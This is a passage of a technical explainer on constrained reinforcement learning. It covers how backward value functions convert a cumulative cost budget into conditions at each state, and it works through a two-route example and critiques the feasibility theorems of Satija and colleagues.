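# Safe reinforcement learning under hard constraints: turning a cumulative cost limit into a limit at each state

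## What is a cumulative cost limit, and why rewrite it state by state?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, collects rewards, and gradually favours the behaviour that earned more of them. Safe reinforcement learning also tracks harm by giving each step a cost, which may represent wear on a robot's joints, fuel use, or time spent where the robot should not be. The designer then sets a cumulative cost limit, which is the maximum total cost allowed in an episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

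Learning under a cumulative cost limit is difficult because the usual algorithms improve an agent's behaviour one state at a time, while the limit applies to the whole run. Several methods therefore convert the limit into a per-state constraint, a condition on the agent's choice at one state that the agent can check without considering the whole run. If the conversion is sound, an agent that meets the condition at every state also stays within the limit, even while it is still learning.

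### States, policies and value functions

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state x, picks an action a and earns a reward r(x, a). It then moves to a random next state x′, with probabilities that depend on x and a but not on how the agent got to x. A policy π gives the probability of each action in every state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state, while a randomised policy may spread it over several.

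The value function V(x) is the total reward the agent can expect from x to the end of the episode if it follows π. The Q-function Q(x, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and only then goes back to following π. Although V is an expected sum over many future steps, it satisfies a one-step recursion, the Bellman equation, as Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out:

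V(x) = average of [ r(x, a) + V(x′) ]

Here the average runs over the actions that π may pick and the next states that chance may pick. (Textbooks usually shrink V(x′) by a discount factor a little below 1. Episodes of limited length can do without it.)

Policy iteration uses this recursion to find good policies by alternating between two steps. In the evaluation step, the agent computes V and Q for its current policy. In the improvement step, it switches to the action with the highest Q in each state. The new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state, and since a finite problem has only finitely many deterministic policies, the procedure eventually stops at an optimal policy. An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can estimate V from experience by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate of V(x) slightly towards r + V(x′) after each observed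 step.

All this works because the agent can improve its choice at one state without changing its choices at the others, and a single deterministic policy is best from every starting state. A cumulative cost limit removes this independence between states.

### Adding a budget

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is a Markov decision process with costs and an upper limit on their expected total. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, give the version that suits the methods here. Each state x has a cost d(x), zero or more. The episode ends after a horizon of T steps. The cost budget d0 is the largest total cost the designer allows. Starting from x0, the policy must satisfy

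E[ d(x0) + d(x1) + … + d(xT) ] ≤ d0

where E is the average over everything chance and the policy might do. A policy that satisfies this inequality is feasible, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest V(x0).

The cost value function D(x) is the expected total cost from state x onward, including the cost at x, under a given policy. It obeys the same kind of recursion as V, so the agent can learn it the same way. The cumulative cost constraint can then be written as D(x0) ≤ d0.

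Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) use the same set-up in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They defend putting the limit on the whole trajectory, arguing that in robot motion planning, resource allocation and finance, safety is more naturally a property of the trajectory than of particular states and actions. This seems right for any harm that accumulates. A thousand passes over rough ground may wreck a robot even though one pass does it little harm, so a designer can't judge safety from a single pass.

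### The two-route example

In a small example, an agent has a cost budget of 6. It begins in a start state of cost 0, then takes route A, which costs 0, or route B, which costs 4, each with probability 1/2. Both routes lead to junction C, which has cost 0 and is where the agent makes its only decision. "Quick" earns a reward of 10 and leads to a state of cost 6. "Slow" earns no reward and leads to a state of cost 1.

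Without the budget, policy iteration chooses quick at C after one improvement step and never changes, because the Q-function there is 10 for quick and 0 for slow. The routes cost 2 on average and quick adds 6, for a total of 8, which is over the budget. Always going slow costs 2 + 1 = 3 on average, which is feasible, but the agent never earns anything and leaves half the budget unused.

The best feasible policy lies in between. If the agent chooses quick with probability p, its expected cost is

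2 + 6p + 1(1 − p) = 3 + 5p

and this stays within 6 as long as p is at most 0.6. The expected reward is 10p, so the agent should go right up to the edge: quick with probability 0.6, for a reward of 6.

The answer involves tossing a coin because a constrained Markov decision process, unlike an ordinary one, may have no deterministic optimal policy. With a single constraint and a fixed starting state, however, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and between only two actions, according to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011).

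Letting the agent remember its route doesn't help it earn more reward under this kind of limit. Suppose the agent always goes quick after A and goes quick after B with probability 0.2. The mean cost and mean reward are both still 6, but the cost is distributed differently across episodes.

| Behaviour at C | Mean cost | Mean reward | Episodes over 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 3 | 0 | none |
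| Always quick | 8 | 10 | 50% |
| Quick with probability 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 30% |
| Quick after A; after B, quick with probability 0.2 | 6 | 6 | 10% |

The last two policies tie on everything the CMDP counts, yet one of them goes over the budget three times as often.

### Why the whole-run limit is awkward

Satija and colleagues point out that cost arises at individual states, but the constraint is cumulative and depends on the entire trajectory. At C, the agent must decide whether quick is acceptable. Quick would bring the total cost to 6 after route A and to 10 after route B, but C is the same state either way and does not record the cost so far. In a longer task, the agent would also need to know its future cost, which depends on choices at later states that it may not have settled yet.

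Requiring D(x) ≤ d0 only at the state where the agent decides is too weak, because it ignores the cost already incurred. At C the cost still to come is 1 + 5p, which is within 6 even when p is 1, so the check accepts the policy that costs 8. Requiring D(x) ≤ d0 at every state is too strict. At B the cost to come is 5 + 5p, so p can be no more than 0.2, and the agent gives up two thirds of the reward it could have had. A sound conversion has to account for the cost already incurred without treating every state as if it were the start.

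The best action in a state can therefore depend on where the agent started, which does not happen in an unconstrained problem. If the two-route agent started at C with a budget of 6, always taking the quick route would be feasible and optimal. When it reaches C from its actual start, it should take the quick route only 60% of the time. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses a sharper case, due to Moshe Haviv, in which the long-run share of time spent in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. With probability 1/2, the process enters a region where 20% of its time is bad and the agent has no choices to make. Otherwise it reaches a state y with two actions, and the higher-reward action leads to a region where 10% of the time is bad. An agent starting at y would take that action, since 10% is within the limit, but an agent starting from the beginning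 is not allowed to, because the average over both branches would be 15%.

Haviv complained that this violates Bellman's principle, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any state the agent reaches. Chong and colleagues reply that the plan is still optimal at y, but for a different problem, because the other branch uses up part of the allowance and leaves a limit of 5% at y. They concede that this is not entirely satisfying, since an agent at y knows that the bad branch did not happen, yet that branch still restricts what it may do. They also show the opposite absurdity. Under a limit on the chance of going broke, someone who wins a sufficiently unlikely lottery should squander the winnings, because going broke after such a rare event hardly changes the overall chance.

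A cumulative limit removes the justification for improving a policy one state at a time. The Bellman optimality equations may no longer hold, as *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes, so working backwards from the end of the episode may not find the best policy. Linear programming still can, by solving for the behaviour at all states at once, but it needs a known model of the environment. Another remedy is to add the resources used so far to the state. This restores the usual theory, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the number of resources, according to *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011). That growth is much less of a problem with a single resource.

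### Expected, almost-sure and instantaneous limits

The inequality that defines a CMDP is an expected constraint, which limits the average cost over many episodes but allows single episodes to exceed the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 25. Out of 100 episodes, 90 cost nothing and 10 cost 100 each. The mean cost is 10, well within the budget, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget.

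Trained agents do behave like this. Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with the same budget of 25. On one task, policies trained with constrained policy optimization, a widely used method, had a mean cost of 19, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. Across all the algorithms and tasks, the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The results from the other combinations of algorithm and task are weaker evidence against relying on averages, because all their mean costs also exceeded the budget.

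An almost-sure constraint is stricter. In the survey by Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the condition reads

P( d(x0) + d(x1) + … + d(xT) ≤ d0 ) = 1

so the limit holds in every episode, except with probability zero. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a close relative, in which the running total must stay within the budget at every moment. (If costs are never negative the two come to the same thing, because the running total cannot fall. With refuelling stops, which they model as negative costs, the two differ.) Their motivating remark is that a car cannot run on expected fuel. They prove that a policy that is optimal under an expected constraint can break the anytime limit by an arbitrary amount. Shrinking the budget to compensate does not rescue it, since the resulting policy can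 be arbitrarily far from the best reward.

In the two-route example, an agent that sees only the junction must always go slow and earn nothing under an almost-sure limit of 6, because any chance of going quick creates some chance of a cost of 10. Wachi and colleagues expect almost-sure formulations to usually bring more safety and less reward.

An instantaneous constraint limits the cost at each time step instead of the total, requiring d(x) ≤ w at every state the agent visits, for some fixed w. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface, however safely it has behaved before. This is the natural form for collisions and breakages, but it is a poor substitute for a budget. With w = 6, the two-route agent may do anything, even if its total cost reaches 10. With w = 5,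 it may never go quick, even after route A, when doing so would meet the budget exactly.

An instantaneous constraint limits the cost of the current step. A per-state constraint derived from a budget is also checked at a single state, but it limits the agent's choice based on a total cost, which may itself be only an expectation. Satisfying such a constraint at every step therefore does not guarantee that every step is safe.

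### Safe at the end, or safe all along

Training produces a long sequence of policies, and Zhao and colleagues sort methods by which of these have to be feasible. Some methods guarantee safety only after convergence, so the final policy respects the limit but earlier ones may not. Others guarantee it during training, so every intermediate policy is feasible too. The stronger guarantee matters whenever the agent learns on real equipment. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) states that poor performance during learning is tolerable but that safety has to hold in every episode.

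Suppose the two-route agent starts by always taking the slow route, at a mean cost of 3. One step of ordinary policy iteration switches it to always taking the quick route, at a mean cost of 8, which exceeds the limit. An algorithm can correct this by gradually lowering the probability of the quick route to 0.6. The final policy meets the limit, but the agent runs policies that exceed it for as many episodes as the correction takes.

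Much of the field offers only the weaker guarantee. Lagrangian methods subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight during training. Chow and colleagues point out that these methods are safe only asymptotically, with little assurance about the policy at any given training iteration. Few of the online algorithms for expected budgets that Wachi and colleagues tabulate have a guarantee during training; DOPE, from 2022, is one that does. In September 2026, *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* still described most existing guarantees as holding only after convergence or only in expectation.

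The main reason to rewrite a cumulative cost limit state by state is to let the agent use something like policy iteration. If meeting the condition at every state guarantees meeting the cumulative limit, the agent can improve its policy at each state by considering only choices that meet the condition there. Ideally, each feasible policy then leads to another feasible policy, a property that Satija and colleagues call consistent feasibility. They give two other reasons. A single-step condition is simple enough that the agent can often find its best permitted choice with a formula, and the quantities in the condition resemble value functions, so the agent can learn them with well-understood methods.

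The conversion can reduce reward, because a condition that guarantees the budget is met may be stricter than the budget itself and rule out some feasible policies. In the two-route example, the best policy under the expected constraint earns 6. A converted limit that let the agent take the quick route at most 40% of the time would reduce that by 2.

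## How do backward value functions turn one budget into a limit at each state?

At junction C of the two-route example, the agent can estimate the cost still to come, but the state doesn't include the cost so far. Satija and colleagues estimate the cost so far with a backward value function, which is the expected cost already incurred by the time the agent is at a state, under a given policy. Adding this to the expected future cost gives an estimate of the whole episode's cost, which the agent can compare with the budget at every state.

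### Splitting the total cost

Pick any time step t in an episode that ends at step T. The total cost is

[ d(x0) + … + d(xt) ] + [ d(xt) + … + d(xT) ] − d(xt)

The current state's cost appears in both brackets, so the last term removes one copy. Now take all the episodes in which the agent is at state x at step t, and average over them. The second bracket becomes the cost value function D(x). The first becomes the backward value function, D←(x). An episode that passes through x therefore has an expected total cost of

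D←(x) + D(x) − d(x)

If the two-route agent always goes slow, D←(C) is 2, because half of its episodes reach C through B at a cost of 4. D(C) is 1 and C itself has no cost, so the sum is 3, the policy's mean cost.

An agent could estimate D← by keeping a running total of its costs and averaging, for each state, the totals it has on arriving there. To learn D← with the faster methods that work for ordinary value functions, it needs a recursion that links each state to the previous state.

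### Running the chain backwards

The ordinary Bellman equation averages over next states, whose probabilities depend only on the environment and the policy's choice in the current state. A backward equation averages over previous states, whose probabilities also depend on how often the agent visits each of them. For example, if a corridor joins a busy room to a quiet one, a person in the corridor probably came from the busy room.

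Bayes' rule gives the exact probabilities. Let η(x) be the stationary distribution, meaning the share of its time steps that the agent spends in x in the long run if it keeps following π. Let P(x′ | x, a) be the probability of moving from x to x′ after action a. The probability that an agent now at x′ was at x and took action a one step ago is

P←(x, a | x′) = P(x′ | x, a) π(a | x) η(x) / η(x′)

The numerator is the long-run frequency of this step, and the denominator is the long-run frequency of being at x′. Each episode of the two-route example lasts four steps, so over repeated episodes the agent spends 1/4 of its time at C and 1/8 at each of A and B. The chance that it came to C from B is therefore (1/8) / (1/4), or 1/2. If the start state instead led to B three times in four, the chance would be 3/4, and the average past cost at C would rise from 2 to 3.

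Applying the formula repeatedly produces a backward Markov chain, a random walk through the agent's probable past. Satija and colleagues take this construction from *Derivatives of Logarithmic Stationary Distributions for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* by Morimura, Uchibe and colleagues (2010), who used it for policy gradient methods. These methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward. A small adjustment changes the agent's actions and therefore the share of time it spends in each state. Most methods left out this change in time spent, which is hard to estimate directly but can be calculated by looking backwards. The derivative of the logarithm of a state's share of time, with respect to the parameters, is the expected sum of the derivatives of the log probabilities of the actions that led there.

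Morimura's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Task-independent Reinforcement Learning Methods based on Policy Gradient* (2008), contains proofs of two facts that backward value functions rely on. Both concern ergodic chains, in which every state can eventually lead to every other and the process does not cycle through the states in a fixed order.

- If the forward chain is ergodic, so is the backward chain, and both have the same stationary distribution. A film of the agent shows each state for the same share of the time whichever way it runs.
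- Take any quantity that adds up over the last K steps before a state. Its expected value is the same whether one samples those steps from the backward chain or runs the ordinary chain and looks at the steps that happened to lead to that state. The condition is that the earliest of those steps starts from a state drawn from η.

### The backward Bellman equation

With the backward chain in place, the recursion is the ordinary one with time reversed:

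D←(x′) = d(x′) + average of D←(x)

The average is over the previous states x, weighted by the probabilities P←. At the start of an episode there is no past, so D←(x0) = d(x0). When an agent runs episodes back to back, it reaches the start state from the last state of the previous episode, so a backward sum that did not stop at the start state would include the costs of all earlier episodes and grow without limit.

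The backward value function is the fixed point of this equation, the only set of values that the right-hand side leaves unchanged. An agent that knows the probabilities can find it by starting from zero everywhere and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. In the two-route example under "always slow", the first sweep gives every state its own cost, which is 4 at B, 1 at the state after slow, and 0 elsewhere. The second sweep averages the values at A and B to give 2 at C. The third adds that 2 to the cost of 1 at the state after slow, giving 3 there, and a fourth changes nothing.

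Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson (2020) developed a general theory of backward value functions in *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is a drone moving at random around four locations, one of which is a charging station. A clockwise move uses 2% of the battery and an anticlockwise move uses 1%. An ordinary value function can predict how much energy the drone will use before its next charge. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate how much it has used since its last charge, given only its present location. They multiply the accumulated energy use by a discount that depends on the state. The discount is zero at the charging station, which excludes energy used before the last charge. An agent with a cost budget needs the same reset at the start of each episode.

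For an ergodic chain, with a mild condition on the discounts, the backward equation provably has a unique fixed point, and applying the equation repeatedly converges to it. However, the expected past cost at a location depends on the time as well as the place. A drone that left the charger one step ago and is now at the next location clockwise has used exactly 2%, but after a hundred steps the expected cost there is an average over many histories. The fixed point is the value this expectation approaches over time. In the two-route example, each state can occur at only one step of an episode, so this problem doesn't arise. In a task where the agent may pass the same place early or late, a single number D←(x) mixes the small past costs of early visits with the larger ones of late visits.

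### Learning it from ordinary experience

Nobody can run a robot backwards, and an agent that is still learning does not know η or the transition probabilities. It needs neither. Write P(x′ | x) for the probability of moving from x to x′ under the policy, whatever the action. Bayes' rule then rearranges to

η(x) P(x′ | x) = η(x′) P←(x | x′)

Both sides equal the long-run frequency of the pair "x, then x′". If the agent collects many ordinary steps and keeps those that end at x′, the previous states occur in the proportions that the backward chain requires. Half of the recorded arrivals at C come from A and half from B, so an agent that averages over arrivals samples the backward chain without having to build it.

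Temporal-difference learning can therefore estimate D← by updating the later state in each step, rather than the earlier one as in ordinary learning. After a step from x to x′, it moves the estimate for x′ towards d(x′) + D←(x). An agent that already learns D can learn D← from the same recorded steps.

The alternative is to regress the running total of cost on the state, which needs no recursion. Zhang and colleagues treat this as one end of a range of methods, which they compared on the drone problem. The methods that relied more on neighbouring estimates did best. Bias disappeared early in training. After that, the main obstacle was random variation in the targets, which is greater when the target is a whole observed history.

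The equivalence between forward and backward samples requires a run to begin in a state drawn from η, but Morimura warns that real runs rarely do. A budgeted agent that learns from complete episodes largely avoids this problem, because its backward sum stops at the start state and needs no earlier samples.

Data from an earlier policy is harder to reuse for backward values than for ordinary ones. If the agent changes its behaviour early in the episode, it reaches later states by different paths, so the backward values there change even if the states themselves don't. To correct ordinary value estimates for data from another policy, the agent usually needs only the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for each action. Zhang and colleagues' backward correction also needs the ratio between the two policies' stationary distributions, which the agent has to estimate separately. They argue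 that working directly on the reversed chain, as Morimura and colleagues did, is feasible only with data from the current policy, and they describe Satija and colleagues' constrained method as limited to such data too.

Zhang and colleagues trace learning backwards in time to work from 2007 on estimating stationary distributions, and to a 2013 application in ranking web pages. In 2020, Satija and colleagues added the step of comparing the result with a budget.

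### Proposition 3.3 and its slack

The sum D←(x) + D(x) − d(x) is the expected cost of the episodes that pass through x. A limit on it is useful only if it implies a limit on the policy's overall expected cost. Satija and colleagues connect the two in their Proposition 3.3:

E[ d(x0) + … + d(xT) ] ≤ average over η of [ D←(x) + D(x) − d(x) ]

If the right-hand side is within the budget, so is the true expected cost.

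Most of the argument is exact. At any fixed step t, averaging the expected episode cost over the states the agent might be in gives the overall expected cost. The inequality comes from the forward term. An agent at step t has T − t steps left, but the proof uses a D(x) that counts T further steps from the current state. Costs are never negative, so the extra steps cannot lower the sum.

The two-route example shows how large this slack can be. Under "always slow", the average on the right is exactly 3, the true cost, if the forward sums stop at the end of the episode. If each sum instead covers four states and runs on into the next episode, the average is 4, so the bound still holds but overstates the cost by a third. If the longer sum were used for the limit at C, it would add the next episode's average route cost of 2, and the agent could go quick with probability at most 0.2, for a reward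 of 2 instead of 6. An agent that knows where its episodes end should stop the sum there, as the calculations below do.

### A linear program at each state

The policy-improvement step can now take the budget into account. Let π be the current policy, with reward values Q(x, a) and cost values Q_D(x, a), the expected cost from x onward if the agent first takes a and then goes back to π. At every state x, Satija and colleagues choose new action probabilities π′(a | x) that maximise

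sum over a of π′(a | x) Q(x, a)

subject to

D←(x) + [ sum over a of π′(a | x) Q_D(x, a) ] − d(x) ≤ d0

This is a linear program because the objective and the constraint are both linear in the action probabilities. It is small, with one unknown per action. It has only one constraint besides the requirement that the probabilities be non-negative and add up to 1, so at least one optimal solution mixes at most two actions.

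The average cost incurred before reaching x is D←(x) − d(x). Under the condition, the expected cost of the agent's new choice can be at most the budget minus this average. The limit therefore shrinks as the average past cost grows, whereas the check D(x) ≤ d0 treats every state as if it were the start.

The condition uses only the old policy's values. The agent works out how much cost it can incur at x by assuming that it followed the old policy before reaching x and will follow it again afterwards. If one update changes its choices at several states, that assumption is false at each of them. Satija and colleagues prove separate theorems on when the updated policy remains feasible and when it earns at least as much reward as the old one.

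### The first update in the two-route example

Start from "always slow". At C the average past cost is 2, so 4 of the budget of 6 remains. Quick costs 6 and slow costs 1. If the agent goes quick with probability p, the condition is

2 + 6p + 1(1 − p) ≤ 6

which allows p up to 0.6. Quick has the higher reward, so the linear program picks p = 0.6. One update has taken the agent from the worst feasible policy to the best one, with a reward of 6, and unlike ordinary policy iteration it never went over the limit on the way.

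The result is exact because the agent's only decision is at C. Nothing before or after C changes, so the old policy's values remain correct for the new policy. The agent also needs to know that the quick action has a cost of 6. It can't learn this by always going slow, so it needs a model or earlier experience of the quick action.

The next table gives the sum D←(x) + D(x) − d(x) at each state, before and after the update.

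| State | Own cost | Backward value | Sum, always slow | Sum, quick with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| After quick | 6 | 8 | not visited | 8 |
| After slow | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

After the update, the average at each stage of the episode is exactly 6. A and B are equally likely, so 4 and 8 average to 6. At the last stage, the average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. The new policy therefore passes the test in Proposition 3.3 with no margin.

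At two individual states, though, the sum is 8. The linear program did not prevent this because its constraint at B was computed on the assumption that the agent would go slow afterwards, which gives a total of 5. The program had no data on the state after quick because the old policy never reached it.

### An average limit and a limit everywhere

At the next update, B has a backward value of 4 and a future cost of 8, including its own 4. The sum exceeds the budget, and the agent has no choice of action at B, so no action probabilities there can satisfy the condition. The state after quick fails in the same way. If the condition has to hold at every state, the linear program has no solution at the second update, even though the current policy is feasible and optimal.

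Proposition 3.3 concerns an average over states, whereas the linear program imposes the same inequality at each state separately. If every term is at most 6, the average is at most 6, so the condition at each state is sufficient. It is not necessary, because a constraint on expected cost lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones, which a limit at every state forbids. The best policy in the example depends on this offset: episodes through A cost 4 on average and make room for episodes through B that cost 8.

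In the example, a policy earns no reward if it has to satisfy the condition at every state it can reach, using its own values rather than a predecessor's. At B the sum is 5 + 5p, so p can be at most 0.2. At the state after quick, the sum is 8 however rarely the agent goes there, because the average past cost is 2 and the state itself costs 6. The agent can satisfy the condition only by never reaching that state, so p has to be 0 and the reward is 0. Haviv's example from the first section fails in the same way, because one of its regions breaks the limit and gives the agent no choices.

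A method that imposed the limit only on the average over states would not lose this reward. But that average depends on the choices at every state, so checking it would bring back the coupling that the conversion was meant to remove. The agent can decide independently at each state because the limit has to hold at each one separately.

At the start state, the backward value equals d(x0), so the sum is D(x0), the expected total cost, and the condition looks like the original constraint. For a finished policy with correct values, checking this one condition would be enough. During an update, however, it restrains only the first action, because the program treats everything later as unchanged. The conditions at later states are needed to restrain the choices at those states.

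The stricter requirement does give some protection. With a budget of 8 instead of 6, the expected constraint would permit "always quick", under which half of all episodes cost 10. The condition at B, 5 + 5p ≤ 8, would limit p to 0.6, so at most 30% of episodes would cost 10. A limit at every state bounds the expected cost of the episodes that pass through each state, which makes it stricter than a limit on the overall average but weaker than an almost-sure constraint.

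It can't do more than that, because no actual episode has the past cost D←(C) = 2; the agent arrives at C with a past cost of either 0 or 4. *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same backward chain to learn the whole distribution of past cost at a state. The policy also observes where the current episode's cost falls within that distribution, so it can take more risk when that cost is low and less when it is high. The method divides the trajectory limit into limits at states by bounding a quantile of the total cost with a quantile of the past cost plus a quantile of the future cost.

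One experiment used a small test problem with a cost limit of 15 to compare the best policy found that used only the state with the best that also used the past. When the limit applied to the mean cost over all episodes, both policies earned a reward of 15.00. This agrees with the two-route example, where remembering the route earned no extra reward. When the limit applied to the mean cost of the highest-cost half of episodes, the state-only policy earned 12.07 and the policy that also used the past earned 14.40. For the highest-cost tenth, the figures were 9.40 and 13.93. Learning an average of the past is therefore reasonable if the limit is itself an average, but it can sacrifice reward if the limit applies to the highest-cost episodes. Tracking each episode's actual past cost removes the need for that average.

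### Episodes as a chain that never ends

Satija and colleagues assume that the decision process is ergodic under every policy, though they acknowledge a gap between this assumption and practice. Yang and colleagues make the same assumption and call it mild. An ergodic chain runs forever, so the assumption doesn't fit well with a budget for an episode, which ends.

The usual way to reconcile the two is to let the chain return to the start state whenever an episode ends. In *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang (2020) shows that every policy then has exactly one stationary distribution, provided that each new episode begins in the same way regardless of how the last one ended and that episodes have a finite average length under every policy. The distribution's value at a state is that state's share of the steps in an average episode, which is zero for states the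 policy never reaches.

The condition covers every state, but the backward value is undefined at any state where η = 0. Under "always slow", the state after quick has η = 0, so the formula for its previous state divides by zero. Assuming ergodicity under every policy excludes this case, but any policy that rules out an action may create it, and a deterministic policy often will. The undefined values matter only when an update sends the agent to one of these states, as in the example.

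Returning to the start can also make the chain periodic. Every two-route episode lasts four steps, so the agent is at the start state at steps 0, 4, 8 and so on, and its probability of being in each state never settles to η. Huang found that the state distribution of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, also kept fluctuating periodically. The distributions for two other simulated robots did settle, one after about 2 average episode lengths and the other after about 24.

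His remedy is to insert a dummy state, with some probability, before an episode begins. Some two-route episodes would then last five steps instead of four, and the rotation would break down because 4 and 5 have no common factor. The dummy state has no reward, so it leaves the values of all other states unchanged. If its cost were also zero, their cost values would be unchanged too. Renumbering the time steps in the recorded data can achieve the same result without changing the environment.

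The rotation has little effect on backward values, because Bayes' rule requires η to exist but does not require the chain to converge to it. It does affect the proof of Proposition 3.3, where Satija and colleagues replace the distribution of states at step t with η by taking a limit over t. However, t can never exceed T, and the limit does not exist in a chain that rotates. This part of the proof is easy to repair when episodes have equal length. Splitting the expected cost at any t gives the same total, so we can average over all the steps of the episode, and the average distribution of states over those steps is η.

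Episodes of unequal length cause more trouble, because η counts steps and a long episode contains more of them. Suppose that slow is literally slower, so that quick episodes last four steps and slow ones last eight, with the extra steps free of cost. Quick episodes cost 8 on average and slow ones 3. If the agent goes quick with probability 0.75, its true expected cost is 6.75, which is over the budget. The average over η is

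(0.75 × 4 × 8 + 0.25 × 8 × 3) / (0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8) = 6

so the policy appears to be exactly on budget. The inequality in Proposition 3.3 has failed, because the cheap episodes last longer and carry more weight. The same would happen to a robot whose costly episodes are the short ones in which it crashes.

The inequality holds again if the designer pads short episodes with zero-cost steps until all have the same length, which makes the average exact. It also holds if the forward sum always counts T further steps, as in the proof, but this means accepting the slack. In both versions of the example, the condition at C still limits quick to 0.6, because the agent passes through C once per episode, however long the episode lasts.

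## When does learning converge without breaking the limit?

An agent that uses the linear program to change its behaviour at several states in one update can exceed the cost limit, because the condition at each state is calculated using the old behaviour everywhere else. Suppose the two-route agent reaches a second junction after the first, with the same quick and slow options. Always going slow now costs 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 on average, which is 2 below the limit of 6. Going quick with probability p at one junction adds 5p to the average cost, so the program allows p = 0.4 at each junction. If the agent makes both changes at once, each adds 2, and the new policy costs 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 on average.

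Satija and colleagues avoid this by limiting how far the policy may move in one update.

### How small a step keeps the policy feasible

Their measure of movement is the total variation distance σ(x), which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities at state x. With two actions, it is simply the change in the probability of either one. Let Dmax be the largest cost a state can have, and let D(x0) be the expected total cost of the current policy. Theorem 3.1, on consistent feasibility, covers updates in which every state satisfies

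σ(x) ≤ (d0 − D(x0)) / (2 Dmax T²)

If the current policy is feasible, so is the next one. The numerator is the unspent part of the budget.

To see why, let the agent follow the new policy π′ for the first t steps of an episode and the old policy π after that. Increasing t by one changes the agent's choice at a single step. This changes the expected cost by

sum over a of [ π′(a | x) − π(a | x) ] × (expected cost after taking a, under the old policy)

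averaged over the states the agent might be in at that step. The cost still to come is between 0 and Dmax T, and the absolute changes in probability add up to 2σ, so one step adds at most 2σ Dmax T. Over T steps, a complete switch to the new policy adds at most 2σ Dmax T². The condition on σ keeps this within the unspent budget.

Satija and colleagues get the same bound from a single matrix calculation with two minor flaws. It inverts I − P, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities. That inverse exists if every episode ends, but not for the ergodic chain they assume, which never ends. One term also has the wrong sign, but this doesn't affect the bound, which holds in both directions.

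The permitted step is tiny. Satija and colleagues' grid-world task has T = 200, a cost of 10 for entering a pit, and a budget of 20. If the current policy leaves half the budget unspent, the limit is

10 / (2 × 10 × 200²) = 0.0000125

or 1.25 in 100,000 at each state. Even a policy with no expected cost could change by only 2.5 in 100,000, so replacing one action with another at a single state would take at least 40,000 updates. A deterministic policy could not change at all, because switching its action at one state is a change of 1. Some of this caution comes from loose counting. Moving probability σ between actions can add at most σ Dmax T, not twice that, and later steps have less future cost left to affect. Tightening both points allows a step about four times as large, which is still only 5 in 100,000.

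The allowed step also shrinks as the policy's cost approaches the limit. In the original two-route example, T is 3 and Dmax is 6, so an agent that always goes slow may raise the probability of quick by at most 3/108, or about 0.028. If it checks the program's condition only at C, each later update closes 4.6% of the remaining gap to 0.6. The agent needs 98 updates to get within 1% of the best policy and never reaches it, whereas the linear program found it in one update. An agent whose policy already costs exactly 6 may not change its policy at all, even to lower the cost.

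### The per-state condition plays no part in the proof

The proof of Theorem 3.1 relies on the small step and the range of possible future costs, not on the per-state condition or the backward value function. Any update this small preserves feasibility, even if it is random or ignores costs. The theorem is therefore no evidence that the conversion itself keeps an agent within its budget, and the two-junction example shows that the conversion alone does not.

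In an appendix, Satija and colleagues give another version for policies that are feasible everywhere, meaning that D(x) ≤ d0 at every state and not only at the start. It permits a change at x of up to

σ(x) ≤ (d0 − D(x)) / (2 T Θ)

where Θ is the largest value of d0 − D←(x′) − d(x′) over all states x′. The backward value function appears here but has no effect. If the start state costs nothing, the largest value occurs there and Θ is simply d0. (If the start state has a cost, the last minus sign should be a plus, as in the linear program, and Θ is again d0.) The limit is looser because d0 takes the place of Dmax T, which is 2,000 in the grid world against a budget of 20. A policy with half its budget to spare from every cell could change by 1.25 in 1,000.

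This version is false as stated. The permitted change at x depends on the spare budget at x, but the change also raises the expected cost from earlier states, where less budget may be left. For example, a two-route agent might choose quick with probability 0.2. Its expected cost from B is then 4 + 2 = 6, which equals the budget, and no other state has a higher expected cost, so the policy is feasible everywhere. At C the expected remaining cost is 2, so the rule permits a change of 4 / (2 × 3 × 6), or 1/9. If the agent uses this change to raise the probability of quick to 0.31, the expected cost from B rises to about 6.6. If every episode went through B, the agent would then have broken the budget itself.

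The proof becomes valid if the numerator is the smallest spare budget across all states. In this example that minimum is zero, so the agent is not allowed to change its policy.

### When reward cannot fall

Theorem 3.2 concerns successive policies from the linear program and promises that V(x) never falls at any state. If the old policy satisfies the program's condition at x, it is one of the program's options there, so the program's choice is at least as good for the next step:

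sum over a of π′(a | x) Q(x, a) ≥ V(x)

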